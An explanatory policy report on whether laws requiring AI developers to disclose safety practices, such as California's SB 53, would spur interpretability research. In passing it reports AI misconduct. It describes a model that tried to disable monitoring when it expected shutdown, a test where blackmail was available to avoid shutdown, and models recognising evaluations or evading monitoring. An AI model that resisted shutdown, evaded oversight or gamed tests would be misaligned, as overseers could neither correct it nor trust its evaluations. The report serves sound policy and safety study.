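# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Safety Practices and Its Effect on Interpretability Research

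## What are interpretability research and safety disclosure?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Safety disclosure is the reporting by AI companies of how they test their models and what safeguards they apply. Some companies do this voluntarily, and some laws now require it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. The aim was for companies to learn from one another and compete to behave responsibly. This report examines the claim that requiring such disclosure would encourage interpretability research.

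### Why a model is opaque to its makers

The developers of a language model choose a design, training text and a learning procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its job well. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Nobody writes specific lines of code for each thing the model does, whereas a programmer who adds a tipping button to a food delivery app can point to the lines that produce it.

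When a user types a question, the model uses its weights to turn the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and eventually into a reply. The developer can print out every one of these numbers but usually cannot explain why they led to this particular reply. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes this to training, during which a model learns its own strategies for solving problems, which its developers did not choose and cannot easily read.

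This kind of opacity differs from secrecy. A disclosure law can force a company to hand over test results it has kept secret, but not an explanation that the company itself does not have.

### Features, circuits and probes

Single neurons, the small units that make up a network, are the obvious place to look for concepts. This worked up to a point in image models, where researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and took input from neurons that detected wheels in the lower part of the picture. But in language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated words. The standard explanation, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

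A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Because the list is so long and so few entries are nonzero at once, each entry tends to represent a single concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

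Some of this account is now disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the work important but somewhat overstated, and did not see it as a sign that interpretability is about to be solved. The term "feature" still applies, because it refers to the pattern, whether one neuron carries it or thousands do.

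A circuit is a set of features that interact to produce a result. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might have memorised the answer, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Someone who sees only the model's answer can't tell which happened, because both produce "Austin".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, works out the capital of the state containing Dallas in two steps, although a memorised shortcut runs alongside them. They first drew an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They had computed the graph on a simplified stand-in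 for the model, so it was only a hypothesis, which they tested by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, notes that researchers have since traced a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

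Anthropic estimated in 2025 that such an explanation takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A company that has traced the Dallas circuit has explained one of the model's answers but very little of the model as a whole.

Probes are cruder and require far fewer resources. A probe is a simple measurement of whether a given concept is present in the activations. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with an imaginary model of three neurons. The researcher records the activations while the model processes various texts about cats, then averages them to get a "cat direction", for instance (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new set of activations, the researcher can multiply each entry by the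 matching entry in the cat direction and add up the products. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665, and (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. A high score suggests that the concept is active, but doesn't show what the model is doing with it. A probe built from too narrow a set of examples will also miss the concept in other settings.

### Judging a model by what it does

Most safety testing does not involve interpretability of this kind. In a behavioural evaluation, testers pose questions or set tasks and score only the model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term black-box access for what this testing requires. White-box access also lets an auditor inspect a model's internals, such as its activations and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if a given number changed slightly. The interpretability described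 above depends on white-box access, but an auditor can also use that access without trying to explain the model. They might use gradients to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, or retrain it slightly to see whether a dormant dangerous ability emerges.

For many purposes, a model's outputs are enough. If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, that is cause for concern even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Reassuring results are harder to trust. Casper and colleagues point out that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

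Deception makes this worse, because testers must then judge a model by behaviour that may itself be deceptive. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where one may learn something from the answer but nobody would base a decision on it. A milder version of the problem has already appeared in the staged scenarios that Anthropic runs before release. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. If the model doesn't blackmail him, that may be because it never would, or because it has recognised the test.

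Interpretability research can help show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a model turns activations into a written description and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction match the original closely. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised an evaluation 16% of the time, though it never wrote that it did. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use among customers who had agreed to share their data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and tries to confirm its findings by other means.

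It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe for test recognition on its model Claude Mythos and then suppressed the concept. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful instructions, while its tendency towards deception or power-seeking barely changed. This is weaker evidence of hidden misconduct than the percentages alone might suggest, though the suppression may have been incomplete.

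Testers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is still a form of output. They may be losing this source of information. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to speed up work on methods that inspect activations directly.

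### The documents and who reads them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. It states which abilities would count as dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. A system card describes a particular model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. An incident report describes what happened when something went wrong. Some developers also write risk reports, which estimate how much danger their models currently pose and include the unfavourable evidence. A safety case argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

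California's September 2025 law, SB 53, made part of this custom mandatory. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the term "frontier AI framework" for the safety framework and requires a transparency report for each new model, which a developer may supply as part of a system card. Developers must also report certain incidents, including deaths and injuries from loss of control over a model. They must report a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers also publish incident reports voluntarily. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists one from 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

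Different readers get different parts of this information. The public, which includes rival companies and academic researchers, gets frameworks and system cards. A regulator may get more, in confidence. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that they use internally. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An auditor, meaning an independent body that checks a developer's claims or its models, can in principle see the most. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. They would also give auditors access to training data, code and the developer's own test results. Amodei has since moved in this direction, calling for mandatory independent testing and for outside evaluators who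 work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, according to Mathur's December 2026 news report, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Disclosure could affect interpretability research differently depending on who reads it. A rival's researchers can learn a new technique from a public system card but not from a confidential filing. An auditor with white-box access can rerun a probe to check the reported result, which someone with only the system card cannot do.

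### Three things a law might increase

"More interpretability" could mean more of any of three activities. The first is research that produces new methods or findings, such as Anthropic's technique for turning activations into text. The second is pre-release testing, which applies existing interpretability methods to a model before its release. The third is compliance reporting, which satisfies a reporting duty without adding new knowledge about the model.

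Interpretability research and its practical use are often closely linked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a new method and reports what it revealed in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The field has also been moving towards practical use. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. Lindsey described a similar turn at Anthropic a year later. More testing therefore doesn't prove that basic research is growing, and could even come at its expense.

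An invented illustration shows how the three would look on paper. Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron, and a law obliges it to describe how it used interpretability. An entry that reports new research might run:

> Existing probes for test recognition failed when Heron encountered the test inside a code repository. We developed a method that distinguishes recognising a test from reading about tests. To check it, we suppressed the signal and observed that Heron's behaviour changed. We have published the code.

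An entry on the use of an existing method:

> Before release, we ran a published probe for test recognition on 4,000 transcripts from our safety tests. It gave a positive reading on 480. We rewrote those scenarios and repeated the tests.

And an entry that amounts to compliance reporting:

> Interpretability is an important part of our approach to safety. Our researchers apply interpretability methods to Heron where appropriate, in line with our safety framework.

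The new method could help anyone who studies a model like Heron. The developer learned from the probe results that 12% of Heron's test transcripts were suspect, but the results did not advance interpretability research more generally. Someone produced the last entry in an afternoon, and it would read the same if nobody had examined the model's internals. All of these entries would satisfy a loosely worded disclosure duty, and a tally of system cards that mention interpretability would count them equally.

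*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, encounters this difficulty in discussing Amodei's proposal. It says the government should know which companies make a sufficient effort at interpretability. According to the memo, required disclosure could help but might not be enough to rank them. It suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, start work on common measures, but concedes that the field may be too young for them.

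## Why require developers to disclose their safety practices?

Most arguments for a disclosure law are based on the fact that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company, not on interpretability. The developer chooses the training data, sees every test result and can watch its staff use the model before release. Legislators, customers and outside researchers see only the released product and whatever the company decides to publish.

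### The gap between developers and everyone else

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual third-party audits of frontier developers. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Nine months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state draws on what developers know but has outsiders check it. The report took no position on any particular bill, but according to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 draws extensively on its recommendations.

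Their main cautionary example is the tobacco industry. In the 1950s outside studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. But the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and lobbied to keep the first warning on American cigarette packs to a single line. Much of what they knew came out only through lawsuits. The 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

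Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of acting as tobacco companies did. AI developers have published a good deal of alarming evidence about their own products, and the California report relies on it. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of tests in which it had been led to expect a shutdown. The tobacco case does not show that AI companies are hiding dangers, but it is a reason not to leave publication to their goodwill, since companies have the most reason to withhold findings that threaten sales.

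A government can use the information to decide which AI systems to buy, whether further rules are needed, and where to send its limited number of investigators. But Bommasani and colleagues think disclosures should often be public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice a technology's harms first.

Bommasani and colleagues call for testing by outsiders as well as disclosure, because a developer can report only what it has found out. Outsiders are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and they do not depend on the company for income. Bommasani and colleagues also want legal protection for employees who report dangers.

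### Why not simply write safety rules?

Requiring disclosure lets lawmakers act early while imposing a fairly light burden, and it produces some of the evidence they lack about AI. They could instead require particular safeguards, as they do for buildings, but for AI they face what an international panel of 96 experts, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave no time to respond.

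In June 2026 Amodei gave similar reasons, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for having wanted transparency first. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have created pointless work while missing the worst risks.

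He says that Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its voluntary safety policy. If the company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% figure seems to be a rough illustration, not a measurement. Still, a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Suppose a law passed in 2023 had required developers to give every model a particular multiple-choice biology exam. They might still be giving it long after every new model passed, with no duty to check whether the same models could break into a bank's computers.

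A disclosure law requires each developer to report which safety tests it ran and what it found. Lawmakers don't have to choose the tests in advance, and they can later make the useful ones compulsory.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a disclosure law. Each large developer would write a safety framework covering at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and harm from models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. The developer would publish the framework on its website and certify that it complies. It would also publish a system card with each new model and update the card whenever it substantially revised the model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. This would help whistleblowers, because existing protections often cover only reports of lawbreaking.

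The proposal does not prescribe particular tests or set a required level of safety for models because, according to Anthropic, evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic also says that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the disclosures would help policymakers decide whether they need further rules.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It already published a safety framework, as did Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the law would have required little new work from it. Anthropic presents this as a merit of the plan, arguing that leading companies had shown they could publish such frameworks and that a legal duty would stop them from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

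### How well voluntary disclosure has worked

Companies have missed or delayed safety disclosures when disclosure was voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to disclose what their models could do and to be open about their risk assessments. xAI signed, but Fortune (2025) reported that it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document much like a system card (Fortune, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, 2025). A longer report seems to have appeared only in late June, months after the full release (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). OpenAI announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", a decision that a voluntary system leaves to each company.

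An advocate can pick incidents like these to suit an argument. Two indices give a broader view.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what a company tells the public about how it built its model, such as how much computing power it used, about the model's abilities, risks and release, and about how people use it afterwards. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material. Two researchers independently scored every answer, agreeing 89% of the time, and resolved their differences by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores.

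Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven scores fell and two rose. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

The drop in the average probably overstates how much openness declined. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged and made some of the rest stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Participation also fell, from 14 companies to seven. Mistral was among those that stopped submitting reports, so its score may partly reflect what the researchers could not find. Meta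 submitted reports in both years but still lost almost half its points. Some of the decline is unrelated to scoring. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Many of the indicators have little to do with safety, so for a safety law the details matter more than the average. Companies commonly publish the results of risk tests, but often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, which would show whether the model had already seen the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from an excellent one.

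The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their openness. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and gave every company a letter grade in each area. The institute then averaged the results. This method relies more on the experts' judgement than a count of disclosures does. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.

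| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

Every company did at least as well on information sharing as it did overall, so in the panel's judgement these companies are better at describing their safety work than at doing it.

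The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share its concerns. Axios also reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which took the bottom four places, did not answer the survey. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or companies that neglect safety may be less inclined to answer questions about it. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

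Legal duties may lead developers to disclose more about their safety practices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing doesn't prove that the deadlines were the cause. Some of the new frameworks also lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

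### What it would cost small firms

Critics at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argue that disclosure laws favour the largest companies. Perault explains in *AI Model Facts* that a law punishing inaccurate or incomplete statements forces a company to check everything it discloses, which takes lawyers and staff time. Large companies may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none. If the work cost $1 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a startup with $5 million would spend 20%. If states demand different disclosures, the startup has to repeat much of the work for each one. It spends money on compliance that would have improved its product, and the market becomes more concentrated. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the American Innovators Network supports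 greater transparency but also fears 50 different state regimes.

The simplest reply is to exempt small firms. SB 53 requires only developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, according to MultiState (2025). Anthropic suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. In the debate over the earlier bill, a16z argued in *SB 1047* that a threshold set in computing power would cover more and more small developers as computing became cheaper. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but SB 53 still uses computing power to decide who must publish transparency reports, so the objection applies to that part of the law.

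Bommasani and colleagues note that developers already produce much of this information for internal use, so the companies that remain covered would not have to start from scratch. They urge states to align their requirements so that companies do not have to report the same information in several ways.

Good records may also save a developer money later. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even when a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats did not carry one. Records of careful testing help a developer defend itself after an accident, though a developer with careless practices has less to gain from documenting them.

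Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet listing a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, where its developer is headquartered, links to its terms of service and perhaps its scores on standard tests. The sheet would be cheap to produce and would help people choose a product, but a legislator would learn almost nothing from it about whether the developer had looked for dangerous abilities or what it had found.

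Perault also argues that broader requirements would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are most likely to uphold a required commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court has ruled on such grounds against two California laws, one that required online companies to assess risks to children and another that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. Perault thinks requiring developers to speculate about future dangers would fail in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same legal test but conclude that lawmakers should stick to facts. A list of the tests a developer ran should be easier to defend in court than a compulsory opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

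### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A detailed safety report could help attackers and competitors. If a developer reveals that its safeguards fail against a certain kind of request, attackers learn what to try. If it explains how it trained a model to resist misuse, competitors get the results of expensive research for free, so the companies that invest most in safety would have the most to lose from disclosure.

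Bommasani and colleagues answer that most useful disclosures do not require this much detail. A developer can describe a general risk, especially one that other models are known to share, without explaining how to exploit it. If it finds a specific flaw, it can warn the people who can fix it before telling the public. It loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can give commercially sensitive information only to the government, provided the government can keep it secure. The researchers believe companies could be much more open without giving up any security or profit.

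IBM's score of 95 offers some support, since the company made six disclosures that no other company made and remains in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable models. It probably has fewer hazardous test results to protect than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic's proposal would let companies redact sensitive passages from their own disclosures. The public couldn't tell whether a redacted passage contained something hazardous or just something embarrassing, but a regulator or auditor with the full text could.

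### Does disclosure restrain anyone?

In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but woefully inadequate as a national standard. The law requires developers to describe their precautions but doesn't require the precautions to be effective. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If it discovered a grave danger in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the danger. If a commitment became inconvenient, the company could publish a new framework without it.

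The group adds that nobody systematically checks what companies report. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Federal rules would also be hard to update, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to act in an emergency. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

xAI provided an example before SB 53 became law. According to the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and offered a justification for doing so. Outsiders could spot the breach because both numbers were available, but this did not stop the release. A law that binds companies to their published frameworks would have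 given the state grounds to act, unless xAI had first raised the limit.

Larger commitments have proved just as easy to change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. The public could see these changes because the companies had published the pledges, but it had no way to enforce them.

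Supporters of disclosure largely accept this criticism. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency alone is insufficient and discuss the risk of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. They defend disclosure as a foundation for outside checks and better-informed rules. Requiring disclosure also proved achievable in California, which enacted SB 53 after the stricter SB 1047 had failed.

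By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time "to go beyond transparency". He wrote that the dangers were no longer hypothetical, pointing above all to the cybersecurity risks that came to light with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted third-party testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would again accuse the company of seeking rules that protect its own dominance.

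This was the sequence he had described, with disclosure first and binding rules once the risks were clearer. The disclosure laws' contribution to the change is harder to judge. His main example was a model his own company had built, and he cited nothing that lawmakers had learned from a mandatory report. SB 53 had been in force for less than six months, so they had had little time to learn from one.

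## What do current laws make developers disclose, and does that include interpretability?

Neither California's SB 53 nor the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice contains the word "interpretability". A developer can comply with SB 53 without examining a model's internals. The European Code comes closer to requiring this, because it gives evaluators access to activations and gradients in some circumstances. It also requires "state-of-the-art" testing, which might come to include interpretability. New York and Illinois have largely followed California, although Illinois will also require an annual audit.

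### The ten topics in a California framework

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), each of these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

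1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. Setting thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
3. Applying safeguards in response to the test results
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
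6. Updating the framework
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. Assessing and managing the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A company doesn't have to describe how it deals with a model that flatters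 its users or gives bad medical advice. It also doesn't have to describe general research into how its models work, unless that research helps it manage the listed dangers.

The statute mentions no model internals except weights, which it treats as something to keep secure. It contains nothing about activations or explaining why a model behaves as it does.

Interpretability could still fit under several of the topics. A company might use a probe to check whether a model recognised that it was being tested for dangerous abilities (topic 2), or to watch for deception while a model works on the company's own code (topic 10). The first topic might matter more in the long run, because if NIST, the US standards agency, published a standard for interpretability tests, every large developer would have to describe how it approached adopting that standard. A developer could presumably meet this requirement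 by writing that it had considered the standard and decided against it.

California would need a new statute to add an eleventh topic or otherwise change the list. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

### Developers report on the tests they chose

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed model. Most of the required contents are basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to carry out their framework.

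The wording of section 22757.12(c)(2)(A) matters most for interpretability. The section covers assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework", so the company's own framework determines which assessments it has to summarise.

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, both commit in their frameworks to testing each new model on 200 hacking tasks and treating a score of 50% as dangerous. Birch also commits to running a probe on the transcripts to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and to rewriting any task it seems to have recognised. Both companies' models score 30%. Alder reports only that score. Birch also reports that the probe gave a positive reading on 80 of the 200 tasks and that the model scored 45% after staff rewrote them.

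Both companies have complied with the law. Readers of Birch's report know that its model is 5 points below the danger line, not 20. Alder's model may have behaved in exactly the same way, but Alder has no such result to report because it never checked.

If Alder's researchers also ran a probe out of curiosity, without the framework calling for it, SB 53 would not require Alder to mention it. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose, but expressly does not require it. Birch has taken on a legal risk that Alder has not, because Birch's framework promises a probe. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty, so Birch would break the law if it skipped the probe to meet a release date.

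Even Birch's report may be of limited use to other researchers, because the law requires only summaries. Birch doesn't have to publish the probe, the examples used to build it, or how often it gives false readings. Another company could learn that such a probe had been useful, but would have to build its own.

### Confidential reports and misleading statements

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries could include interpretability results, but the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

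Incident reports are even shorter, and developers never have to explain why the model acted as it did. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report its date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

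When the incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, the 15-day reporting period never begins if the developer doesn't discover the deception. Interpretability might expose some of this deception, but SB 53 does not require anyone to search a model's internals for it.

The ban on misleading statements does apply to what companies choose to say about interpretability. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would run a considerable risk of violating the ban if it ran one probe on a few dozen conversations and then announced that it had inspected a model's internals and ruled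 out a plan to escape control.

Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose Alder's private probe had shown that its model recognised many of the hacking tasks, but Alder published the 30% score as evidence of safety without mentioning this. The score would be accurate, but California's attorney general could argue that presenting it as evidence of safety was misleading. The statute has no separate rule on omissions, so the result would probably depend on how a court read Alder's statement as a whole.

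Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could plausibly redact the details of a probe that monitors a model for sabotage, because those details might help someone train a model to evade it.

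Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that just qualifies as a large developer, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section doesn't apply to smaller developers, even though they must also publish the basic transparency report.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley groups the RAISE Act with SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act because they all require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley lists the duties these laws commonly impose as transparency reports, system cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. The list does not include interpretability.

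New York will give developers less time to report safety incidents than California does. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article on the news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Faster reporting gives officials earlier warning but leaves developers less time to investigate what happened inside the model.

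Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's ten framework topics almost word for word, and its section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits does not mention interpretability. The act requires developers to provide their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check claims about models more easily. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027 and have a framework from January 2028.

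Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but the period starts earlier than in California, once the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A probe reading that suggested deception, together with suspicious activity in the logs, might start the 72 hours before anyone had proved what the model did.

Illinois's main addition is an independent audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that California and New York have no equivalent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may forbid copying or require the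 auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving this report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

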